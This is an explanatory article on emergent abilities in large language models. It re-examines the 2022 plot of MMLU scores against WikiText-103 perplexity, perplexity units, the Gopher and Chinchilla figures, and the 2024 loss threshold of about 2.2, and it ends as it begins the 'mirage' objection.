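# Emergent abilities plotted against WikiText-103 perplexity

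## Emergent abilities, training compute and perplexity

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted the exam scores of two families of these models against how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles. The result looked much like their plot of scores against training computation. In both, scores stayed near the level of guessing and then jumped. The plots were similar because, in those two families, the models trained with more computation also predicted text better.

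### What counts as an emergent ability

Most changes from enlarging a language model are gradual. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model, its training data and its training compute grow. Doubling the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) reduces the error by about 5%, and some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

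Scores on particular tasks don't always follow the same pattern. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays flat near chance, then rises well above chance past some scale. Someone who had only the small models' scores would extend the flat line and miss the rise. The definition therefore implies that the ability can't be predicted from the same score in smaller models, but it leaves open whether some other measurement could predict it.

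The usual example is three-digit addition and subtraction by GPT-3, a family of eight models from OpenAI. The test uses few-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows the model some solved problems and then a new one, with no further training. Accuracy is close to zero below a threshold that Wei and colleagues put at about 2·10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the unit of training compute), which corresponds to the model with 13 billion parameters.

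The threshold is less precise than it sounds. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter model gets fewer than 10% of three-digit problems right, while the 175-billion-parameter model gets 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a blog post about their own paper, Wei and Tay even count the 13-billion-parameter model as part of the flat stretch of the curve. Nearly all of the rise falls between these two neighbouring models, and the larger took almost 14 times as much compute to train as the smaller. GPT-3 has no model in that gap, so we can't tell from these points whether accuracy rises abruptly or fairly gradually.

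### Three measures of scale that moved together

"Scale" can mean training compute, the number of parameters, or the amount of training text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Arithmetic ties the three together. By the rule of thumb in Kaplan and colleagues, training costs about six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where C is compute in FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the 13-billion GPT-3 model and its 300 billion tokens this gives 2.3·10^22, which matches the threshold above.

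All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher models, described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), were trained on about as many, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the same was true of most large models of the time. When the number of training tokens, D, is fixed, compute is proportional to parameter count. On the logarithmic axes used for these plots, replacing one with the other therefore shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. Wei and colleagues drew no plots against training data because, in many families, every model would sit at the same point on that axis.

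Chinchilla, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced, broke this pattern. It has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the two models used about the same compute. They therefore nearly coincide when plotted against compute, even though Gopher has four times as many parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that no single number captures scale, and that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables. Perplexity was another candidate, but it measures how well the trained model predicts text, whereas compute, parameters and data are inputs to training.

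### Loss and perplexity

At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Averaged over a text of T tokens, with p_i the probability given to the i-th, the loss and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i, \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = \exp(L)$$

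Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A model that assigned equal probability to eight words at every step would have a perplexity of exactly 8. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, small changes in loss look larger in perplexity. For example, a drop of 0.1 in the loss cuts perplexity by almost a tenth.

Rae and colleagues report that the largest Gopher model has a perplexity of 8.12 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its average loss is therefore ln 8.12 ≈ 2.09 nats per word (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits).

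Rae and colleagues give Gopher's WikiText-103 perplexity as 8.12 without stating a unit, so reading it as perplexity per word is an inference. They also report a loss of 0.566 bits per byte on the same collection, where a byte is roughly one letter. A perplexity of 8.12 equals a loss of 2.09 nats, or 3.02 bits, per unit, so the unit must average about 5.3 bytes. That is about the length of an English word with its space, and too long for Gopher's own tokens, which average 3.75 bytes in the books of its training data (2.1 terabytes split into 560 billion tokens).

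This may look like pedantry, but the unit changes the number a good deal. The WikiText-103 test text has 245,566 words, and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) in *Megatron-LM* (2019) splits it into 270,329 tokens. The paper adds up the loss over the tokens but divides by the number of words, to stay comparable with older models that read whole words. Applying its ratio of tokens to words to Gopher's loss gives a sense of the differences:

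| Loss averaged over | Nats | Bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2.09 | 3.02 | 8.12 |
| Tokens, at the ratio in *Megatron-LM* | 1.90 | 2.74 | 6.70 |
| Bytes | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.48 |

Every row uses the same model and text. A reader comparing a per-token perplexity of 6.70 in one paper with a per-word perplexity of 8.12 in another would mistake the difference in units for progress.

Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Gopher's perplexity is 8.12 on WikiText-103 and 7.75 on Curation Corpus, a summarisation dataset. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives Gopher's WikiText-103 perplexity as 7.75. This looks like the Curation Corpus figure copied from the neighbouring column, but a difference in how the two teams ran the test could also explain the discrepancy.

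For models with different tokenizers, the usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends perplexity per word or per byte, or bits per byte, and calls all of them independent of the tokenizer. The conversion, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes it, is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

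with L in nats per token.

Bits per byte is an improvement, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that it still depends on the tokenizer. They took untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability. The loss per token is then ln V, so the model with the smallest vocabulary has the lowest loss even though no model has learned anything. Dividing by bytes is meant to remove this effect, but on English web text the untrained models still look best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. They also compared trained models that had the same layers and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated weakly with task scores on all four benchmarks, from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong link would give a value near −1. Loss is a much safer measure for comparing models that share a tokenizer,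 and Gopher and Chinchilla nearly do, with about 94% of their tokens in common.

### MMLU and WikiText-103

The exam in the 2022 plot is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, largely from free online practice exams. One economics question requires identifying an example of supply-side fiscal policy, and the correct option is lower taxes on research and development of new technology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Online crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%. To test a model, they showed it up to five solved questions and then a new one. The model's answer was the letter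 from A to D to which it gave the highest probability.

MMLU scores showed an emergent pattern from the start. The GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the model with 175 billion scored 43.9%.

Merity, Xiong and colleagues introduced WikiText-103 in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) because the standard test text then, the Penn Treebank, was small, all in lower case and limited to 10,000 distinct words. They built it from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". The 103 refers to its 103 million words of training text, which come from 28,475 articles. Another 60 articles are used for validation and 60 for the final test, and perplexity is normally measured on one of these small held-out sets. Researchers still use WikiText-103. According to *Byte Language Models*, it is part of the validation text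 for OLMo 3, an openly released model.

Well-edited encyclopedia prose is a narrow sample of the text a model is trained on, but perplexity on it can still indicate general predictive skill to some extent. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on several other kinds of text and found that the loss on each fell in step with the loss on the training text, with a roughly constant gap between them. However, their models all had the same training data. A model trained on more Wikipedia text could score better on WikiText-103 without being better at anything else.

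### Loss as a measure of the model, and of its answers

The literature on emergence uses loss in two ways that are easy to confuse. The perplexity plot uses loss on general text as a measure of the model and puts it on the horizontal axis, where compute usually goes. The vertical axis still shows exam accuracy.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Wei and colleagues plot a different loss against compute to check whether all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. This loss replaces accuracy on the vertical axis and is the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer of a task. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, the loss of Google's LaMDA models fell steadily at sizes where their accuracy remained close to chance.

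A falling loss on the correct answer is not enough to show that a model is getting better at choosing it. On the three of the six tasks that were multiple-choice, loss fell for the wrong answers as well as the right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply.

The two losses have the same mathematical form, which is probably why people run them together. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the probability of a correct answer y to a prompt x as

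$$p(y \mid x) = \exp(-\ell(y \mid x))$$

where ℓ is the loss on that answer, and then explain why ℓ need not equal the loss on the training text. The training loss is an average over every token of every document, and documents differ. If nothing like the question occurred in training, the loss on the answer also depends on how well the model generalises, which may vary with its size. The proportions make the point too. The MMLU test set has 14,079 questions, each with a one-letter answer, and a GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens. A model could go from hopeless to perfect on those letters with no visible effect on an average of that size. Whether loss on general text predicts exam scores is thus something to find out by experiment. The definitions don't settle it.

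### What the choice of axis decides

By definition, an emergent ability can't be predicted from earlier scores on the same task, so anyone who wants warning of the next one has to track some other measure. WikiText-103 perplexity, the plot's horizontal axis, is one candidate. Wei and colleagues point out that harmful behaviours could emerge the same way useful skills do, without anyone training for them.

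Developers know a model's training compute before training begins, but compute has been a poor predictor of abilities across model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, while Google's PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance, despite having fewer parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes in architecture may explain the difference. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. Someone who tracked only compute would have expected these abilities to appear later than they did.

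Perplexity can reflect improvements in data or model design, because these should help the model predict text better. But someone must train the model before measuring its perplexity, or else forecast its loss from a scaling law. Plotting abilities against perplexity also doesn't show in advance at what perplexity an ability will appear. The comparison is useful across model families only if two models with the same perplexity can do roughly the same things, however they reached it. Du and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they redefined emergent abilities by pre-training loss instead of model size.

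## The 2022 plot of MMLU scores against perplexity

The 2022 paper gives the perplexity plot one figure and a few paragraphs near the end. Wei and colleagues offered it as an example of plotting performance against something other than scale. It covers one benchmark, MMLU, and eight models, four from the Gopher family and four from the Chinchilla family. An appendix repeats the plot for MMLU's four groups of subjects. The paper includes dozens of other emergent abilities, such as three-digit arithmetic, but plots none of them against perplexity.

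### The six panels

The figure has two rows of three panels. The top row plots compute against parameters, WikiText-103 perplexity against compute, and perplexity against parameters. The bottom row plots MMLU accuracy against compute, parameters and perplexity, with a line marking random guessing. The perplexity axis runs backwards, from 20 on the left to 5 on the right, so that better models lie further right, as they do in the other panels. Its scale appears to be logarithmic, with tick marks at 20, 15, 10, 7 and 5.

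In all three lower panels, the smaller models in each family score close to random guessing and the largest scores far above it. Wei and colleagues attribute the panels' similarity to the correlation shown in the top row, since perplexity and training compute "happen to be highly correlated" in these two families.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model's MMLU score is the same in all three lower panels, so changing the horizontal axis can only move the points sideways. Any measure that places the largest model of each family last will produce a plot with some low scores followed by one high score. Perplexity does this, and so would the amount of electricity used in training. A new axis can change only the spacing of the points and the position of one family relative to the other.

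Wei and colleagues didn't expect the correlation to last. They point to retrieval-augmented models, which look up passages in a text database while predicting and may reach a low perplexity with less compute and fewer parameters than ordinary models. They also warn that differences in training data complicate comparisons of perplexity between model families. They conclude, as they had about compute, that emergence is probably a function of "many correlated variables".

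### Rebuilding the Gopher half

The figure has no values marked for its points, but most of the values are available elsewhere. Wei and colleagues list the training compute in an appendix, and Rae and colleagues report the perplexities and MMLU scores.

| Gopher model | Training FLOPs | WikiText-103 perplexity | Loss (nats) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 million | 7.51·10^20 | 19.48 | 2.97 | 25.7% |
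| 1.4 billion | 2.52·10^21 | 14.29 | 2.66 | 27.3% |
| 7.1 billion | 1.28·10^22 | 10.81 | 2.38 | 29.5% |
| 280 billion | 5.46·10^23 | 8.12 | 2.09 | 60.0% |

The compute of the largest model is a little uncertain. The table's figure assumes 325 billion training tokens, but Rae and colleagues give 300 billion, which would make the compute about 5.0·10^23. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives 5.76·10^23. These differences hardly show on a logarithmic axis. The Chinchilla half is harder to rebuild because that paper gives a WikiText-103 perplexity only for its 70-billion-parameter model.

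The Gopher curve isn't quite flat even among the smaller models. Wei and colleagues describe the 7-billion-parameter models of both families as performing "around random (25%)", but Gopher's scored 29.5%. (That figure matches an average over all questions. Averaging the 57 subject scores gives 30.0%.) With about 14,000 questions, guessing would nearly always score within a point of 25%. Part of the excess may come from a preference for one answer letter, which can raise the score when the right answers are unevenly spread over the four letters. On high school statistics, for instance, the three smaller models scored 38.4%, 25.5% and 47.2%, and it is hard to see how learning statistics would produce that sequence. Even so, the smaller models' overall scores seem better described as rising slowly, by about two points per model, than as flat.

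The phrase fits Chinchilla better. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested three Chinchilla-family models on MMLU in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). The 1-billion-parameter model scored 25%, the 7-billion model 26% and the 70-billion model 68%.

### The four subject groups

The appendix on MMLU splits the scores into humanities, social science, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other", which includes medicine and business. One figure compares the largest model in each family with the family's 7-billion-parameter model. Another has twelve panels, one for each group on each of the three axes. Wei and colleagues found the largest jumps in social science and humanities and the smallest in STEM. Within each group, the curve had much the same shape on all three axes, as it must when the axes rank the models in the same order.

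Averaging the subject scores that Rae and colleagues published for Gopher, with each subject counting equally, gives the same ranking:

| Group | Gopher 7.1 billion | Gopher 280 billion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 31.0% | 71.2% | 40 |
| Humanities | 28.0% | 65.8% | 38 |
| Other | 31.4% | 63.5% | 32 |
| STEM | 29.8% | 47.6% | 18 |

The group averages hide a lot of variation. High school government and politics rose from 38.9% to 83.9%, while high school mathematics went from 23.0% to 23.7% and abstract algebra fell from 28.0% to 25.0%. Rae and colleagues saw no upward trend with model size in either mathematics subject. If "the MMLU ability" appears at some perplexity, that perplexity can't be the same for every subject, since 8.12 was low enough for good scores in politics but apparently not in algebra. The overall curve averages 57 subject curves that may bend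 at different perplexities, which could make the overall rise more gradual than the rise in any one subject.

### How the spacing changes the picture

Each step up the Gopher family cuts perplexity by about a quarter. The steps in compute are much less even: the second model used 3.4 times as much as the first, the third 5.1 times as much as the second, and the fourth 43 times as much as the third. The last step, where nearly all the improvement happens, therefore covers different shares of the two logarithmic axes:

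$$\frac{\ln(5.46\cdot 10^{23} / 1.28\cdot 10^{22})}{\ln(5.46\cdot 10^{23} / 7.51\cdot 10^{20})} \approx 0.57, \qquad \frac{\ln(10.81 / 8.12)}{\ln(19.48 / 8.12)} \approx 0.33$$

The same 30.5-point rise covers 57% of the compute range but only 33% of the perplexity range. If the points span the same width in both plots, the final segment is about 1.7 times as steep against perplexity as against compute. It is also about 13 times as steep as the segment before it when plotted against perplexity, compared with about 6 times against compute. The logarithms of compute and perplexity have a correlation of −0.96 across the four Gopher models, but even a correlation that strong allows the models to be spaced quite differently on the two axes.

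The last step is short on the perplexity axis because Gopher predicted text less well than the trend in smaller models implied. Rae and colleagues plotted loss against parameters on logarithmic axes and found a roughly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. On many text collections, the loss of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher was noticeably higher than this line predicted. They suggest that the model had too little training or that the trend itself changes at that size. Some of the extra steepness may therefore come from inefficient training, so it doesn't necessarily mean that MMLU skill depends on perplexity in an especially sudden way.

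Some critics have argued that logarithmic axes create the appearance of emergence. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied by redrawing the arithmetic plot with compute on a linear axis, where the spike remained. But if Gopher's MMLU scores were plotted that way, the last step would fill 98% of the width, and the big improvement would become a long line with a gentler slope than the small gains before it. A logarithmic axis is still the natural choice for models whose compute differs by a factor of 700, but with only four points, how sharp the improvement looks depends as much on the axis as on the models.

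More importantly, the figure has no Gopher model between perplexities of 10.81 and 8.12. In that gap, MMLU accuracy could stay near 30% until perplexity reaches 8.5 and then jump, or it could climb steadily by about 11 points for every 0.1-nat drop in loss. Both curves pass through all four points, so the data are consistent with either a threshold or a smooth bend.

GPT-3's largest model, trained with 3.14·10^23 FLOPs, scored 43.9% on MMLU, about halfway between the two Gopher results. Models can therefore have part of the ability, but this score doesn't show how wide the transition is. GPT-3 can't be plotted against WikiText-103 perplexity because, as Rae and colleagues note, OpenAI withheld its results on all language-modelling benchmarks except the Penn Treebank. Filling the gap between the Gopher results would take many more models trained in a comparable way, as in the later study in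 which Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss.

### Chinchilla and Gopher at equal compute

Within each family, compute, parameters and perplexity all rank the models alike. The two largest models are the exception, and they are the most informative part of the figure. Wei and colleagues list 5.63·10^23 FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.46·10^23 for Gopher, a difference of 3%, which is smaller than the uncertainty about Gopher's compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports these results:

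| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| WikiText-103 perplexity | 7.16 | 7.75 |
| MMLU | 67.6% | 60.0% |

The two models used almost the same amount of compute, but their scores differ by 7.6 points. The smaller model scores higher despite having fewer parameters, and it also has the lower perplexity, so perplexity predicts which model does better.

It even gets the size of the difference about right. Between its 7.1- and 280-billion models, the Gopher family gained about 107 points per nat of loss. Chinchilla's loss is lower than Gopher's by ln(7.75/7.16) ≈ 0.08 nats, so the same slope would predict a lead of about 8 points. The agreement depends, however, on which of the two published Gopher perplexities one uses. With the 8.12 that Rae and colleagues report for Gopher, the difference in loss is 0.13 nats and the predicted lead 13 points. (The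 choice matters much less for the spacing: with 7.75, the last Gopher step covers 36% of the perplexity range instead of 33%.)

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* advises caution about the perplexities. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the test articles, which would lower perplexity without any gain in skill. The paper therefore gives more weight to benchmarks such as MMLU, where it considers leakage less of a concern. That ranking is debatable, because Rae and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled the WikiText-103 test text but applied no such filter for MMLU, which is newer than their dataset. Many MMLU questions come from practice exams that are free online, so leakage could have improved Chinchilla's MMLU score as well as its perplexity.

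Chinchilla's advantage extends well beyond Wikipedia. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every tested part of the Pile, a collection that includes books, computer code and legal opinions, and it scored higher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It scored lower on four, including formal logic and college mathematics, so lower perplexity didn't come with a higher score in every subject.

The two models also differ in their optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and in the numerical precision of the stored parameters. Which of these changes improved Chinchilla matters little for choosing an axis, since perplexity reflected the improvement and compute didn't. But this is only one pair of models, and an easy case for perplexity, because the same company trained both on differently weighted samples of the same dataset.

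### Progress that accuracy doesn't register

The vertical axis of the plot measures only whether answers are right or wrong, so a model whose confidence in the right option rises from 5% to 20% scores no higher if it still ranks another option first. Wei and colleagues found this kind of hidden progress on six BIG-Bench tasks when they looked at the LaMDA models' loss on the right answers. Three of the tasks required the model to write an answer: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words. On these three, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOPs got nearly every answer wrong, but their loss was already falling.

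This didn't make the jumps predictable. On the three writing tasks, the loss curve had an "elbow" where accuracy began to rise sharply, so extending the earlier part of the curve would have missed the change in slope. Wei later described the loss as only slightly smoother than accuracy for modified arithmetic, and as having a large kink for phonetic transliteration. Scores that give partial credit also rose sharply at the same scale. The evidence is weaker for logical arguments, one of the three multiple-choice tasks, because it has only 32 examples.

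Wei and colleagues ran no such analysis for MMLU, but Lieberum and colleagues changed the scoring in another way. They compared the usual method, which looks at the probability of the answer's letter, with one that looks at the probability of the answer's text:

| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

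The 7-billion model evidently had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to pick the right letter. Scoring by text shrinks the final jump from 42 points to 33, so roughly a fifth of it seems to come from the skill of matching an answer to its label. A second test supports this reading. Lieberum and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that required no factual knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given token, and only the largest of the three models beat chance.

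They suspect that this skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network. If so, a modest amount of extra training on the format could make the MMLU jump appear in a smaller model while barely changing its perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

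## The loss threshold found by Du et al. in 2024

Eight models were too few to show whether MMLU scores follow perplexity itself or the model size and compute that varied with it. Separating these requires models of different sizes that reach the same loss, such as a small model trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on little. Du and colleagues trained such models in 2024. On four hard benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

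### Earlier plots of scores against loss

Plotting performance against loss predates the 2022 figure. In a 2020 blog post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden plotted the few-shot scores of the eight GPT-3 models against their loss on held-out text to forecast how larger models would perform. All eight were trained on the same amount of text, which was more than the small ones could use efficiently, so a trend against model size would have underestimated what larger models could gain from proper training.

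Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, most of which improved roughly linearly with the logarithm of the loss. Arithmetic and word unscrambling didn't improve at all at first, then improved very fast. Finnveden attributed this to the tasks being narrow, so that a model that starts to learn the trick can soon apply it throughout the task. This pattern, which Wei and colleagues called emergence two years later, was already visible when performance was plotted against loss.

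The post also states the assumption behind such plots, that small models trained on a lot of data aren't systematically better or worse at tasks than large models trained on little data when both predict text equally well. Finnveden was "quite happy to make this assumption", but it couldn't be tested with the GPT-3 models. They were all trained on the same amount of data, so ranking them by loss was the same as ranking them by size.

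Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested this with Meta's openly released OPT models. They evaluated checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of six models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. The models had 125 million to 175 billion parameters and shared the same tokenizer and training data. Smaller models, except the very smallest, had higher average accuracy than larger ones at equal compute, while larger models were more accurate at equal numbers of training tokens. The six accuracy curves largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity on held-out text.

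On six "breakthrough" tasks, the finished models improved suddenly with size. Average accuracy on these tasks rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8. On individual tasks, though, accuracy was noisy but grew fairly smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, and Xia and colleagues concluded that much of the suddenness came from looking only at finished models. When they generated text to which the 125-million model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion model did, the larger models first got better at predicting it and then got worse, while the smallest kept improving. So models with equal perplexity can differ in what they predict. Because all the OPT models had the same training data, Xia and colleagues warned that the link between perplexity and behavior could be weaker across models with different data or architectures.

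### How the study separates loss from size and compute

Du and colleagues kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed and varied only model size and training length. The corpus had four English tokens for every Chinese one, and about 80% of the English part came from CommonCrawl web pages. The architecture was close to LLaMA's. Since 93.4% of the documents appeared only once, the training loss was mostly computed on text the model hadn't seen before.

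Most of the evidence comes from three long training runs. The compute figures below are calculated using six operations per parameter per token. The checkpoint counts are calculated from how often the team saved a copy of the model, which was about every 43 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Checkpoints, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7·10^22 | 70 |
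| 6 billion | 3 trillion | 1.1·10^23 | 70 |
| 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4.8·10^23 | 58 |

Each training run passes through a range of losses, and the ranges overlap. A late checkpoint of a small model can therefore have the same loss as an early checkpoint of a larger one, even though the two differ in size and compute. If loss determines performance, they should score alike. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's entire training used as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter model's first 140 billion tokens, so if compute determines performance, those two checkpoints should score alike instead. The 2022 plot had only one such pair, Chinchilla and Gopher at equal compute, and none at equal perplexity.

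Developers normally lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of training, which improves the final model. Intermediate checkpoints haven't had that benefit, so Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They ended each run's learning-rate schedule at its own last token, so every point from these runs is a finished model.

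The tests were six English benchmarks and a Chinese counterpart for each:

| Kind of task | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions without a source text | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC |
| Exams | MMLU | C-Eval |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese |

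### One curve for all sizes, and a bend at 2.2

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of the three long runs fell on a common curve on each of the 12 benchmarks. On TriviaQA, for example, points from two model sizes were indistinguishable around a loss of 2.00. When they plotted scores against compute, the three sizes gave separate curves on most tasks. Against loss, the 28 finished models also largely shared one curve per task. A single loss, averaged over both languages, predicted the Chinese scores as well as the English ones.

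Du and colleagues found similar overlap in models from other developers, including Pythia, a suite of open models with published checkpoints, on six tasks. The overlap also held for most of the LLaMA points, which they read off the figures in Meta's paper. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss while its loss was above 1.8. Its loss was that high only for about the first 10% of its training tokens, and nobody outside Meta could investigate the cause without the checkpoints.

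The shape of the curve depended on the task. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the outset as the loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. Chance is 25% on the MMLU and C-Eval exams and close to zero on the GSM8K word problems, where the model has to write out a number. Du and colleagues describe the climb as gradual, so the curve bends at the threshold, a less abrupt change than the word "emergent" suggests.

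Scores on these four benchmarks start to rise at the same loss, which is odd because the benchmarks are so different. Du and colleagues suggest that these are the hardest of the 12. RACE, like MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, but its answers are in the accompanying passage, and its scores rose from the start. Difficulty is a vague explanation, since it doesn't explain why exams and word problems should be equally difficult. The shared threshold does count against one alternative. Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla models learn to match answers to letters late, which could delay the rise on MMLU and C-Eval, but the word problems have no letters to match.

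There is much less evidence for the threshold than for the common curves, because it comes only from the three long runs. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four benchmarks, which is consistent with a threshold they hadn't yet passed but doesn't show where it is. The largest Pythia model was also at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had published no curves for LLaMA on either. Du and colleagues did find tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, but these results came from the same three runs. Repeating the experiment would be expensive, since training the 32-billion-parameter model alone took 20 days on 2,048 A100 chips.

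### Redefining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues used these results to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss but present in models with lower loss. They cite Wei and colleagues for the older definition, which is based on model size, but don't mention the perplexity plot or cite Finnveden's post. The earlier plots anticipated the new definition, but there is no sign that they influenced it.

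In symbols, let performance be 0 at the level of guessing and let η be the loss threshold. Performance at loss L is then

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where f rises as the loss falls. Nothing in the formula requires f to start from zero at the threshold, so it allows a jump as well as a bend.

To connect this with the older definition, Du and colleagues use a known scaling law. When the number of training tokens is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N as

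$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α_N are constants fitted to data. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size N_η at which a model reaches the threshold:

$$N_\eta = N_0 \cdot (\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

Substituting the scaling law into the first formula then gives performance P as a function of size:

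$$P(N) = \begin{cases} f(L(N)) & \text{for } N > N_\eta \\ 0 & \text{for } N \le N_\eta \end{cases}$$

A threshold in loss looks like a threshold in model size when all the models in a family have the same amount of training data, as in the GPT-3 and Gopher families.

For example, suppose the constants are L∞ = 1.7, N₀ = 250 million, α_N = 0.25 and η = 2.2, all invented for illustration. Then η − L∞ is 0.5, and 0.5 to the power −4 is 16, so the ability appears at 16 × 250 million = 4 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.41 and score at chance, while a 32-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 2.00 and score above chance.

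The required model size is very sensitive to the threshold. It is 9.8 billion parameters at η = 2.1 and 1.9 billion at η = 2.3, so a threshold of "about 2.2" with no stated margin of error allows only a rough forecast of size. The required size also depends on the training data. If more tokens lowered L∞ to 1.6 and left the other constants unchanged, 1.9 billion parameters would be enough at η = 2.2. This is how the new definition accounts for small models, such as LLaMA-13B, that outperform much larger ones after longer training.

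### Why 2.2 can't be read onto the Gopher plot

A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of exp(2.2) ≈ 9.0. Gopher's MMLU score jumps between perplexities of 10.81 and 8.12, but this doesn't show that the two studies found the same threshold, because their measurements differ. Du and colleagues averaged the loss per token over a mixture of English and Chinese, using their own tokenizer. Gopher's figures are for English Wikipedia articles and are apparently per word. Converting them to per-token perplexities at the ratio in *Megatron-LM* gives about 8.7 and 6.7, which puts 9.0 outside the range, though the conversion doesn't correct for the difference in texts.

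GPT-3 gives a clearer reason to be careful about applying the threshold to losses measured on other text. In Finnveden's plot, the fourth-smallest GPT-3 model, which is about the size of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), has a loss of 2.2. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters had lower losses, and all three scored around 25% on MMLU. If a loss of 2.2 meant the same thing on OpenAI's text as on Du and colleagues' corpus, these three models should have been past the threshold.

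Du and colleagues caution that losses from different training corpora aren't directly comparable. They suggest evaluating models on a public validation set, using perplexity adjusted for vocabulary size. WikiText-103 is one such set, so following their suggestion could produce an axis similar to the one used in 2022.

### The objection that metrics create the jumps

All of this assumes that the models themselves change abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that in many published cases the models improve smoothly, and the researcher's choice of score makes the improvement look sudden.

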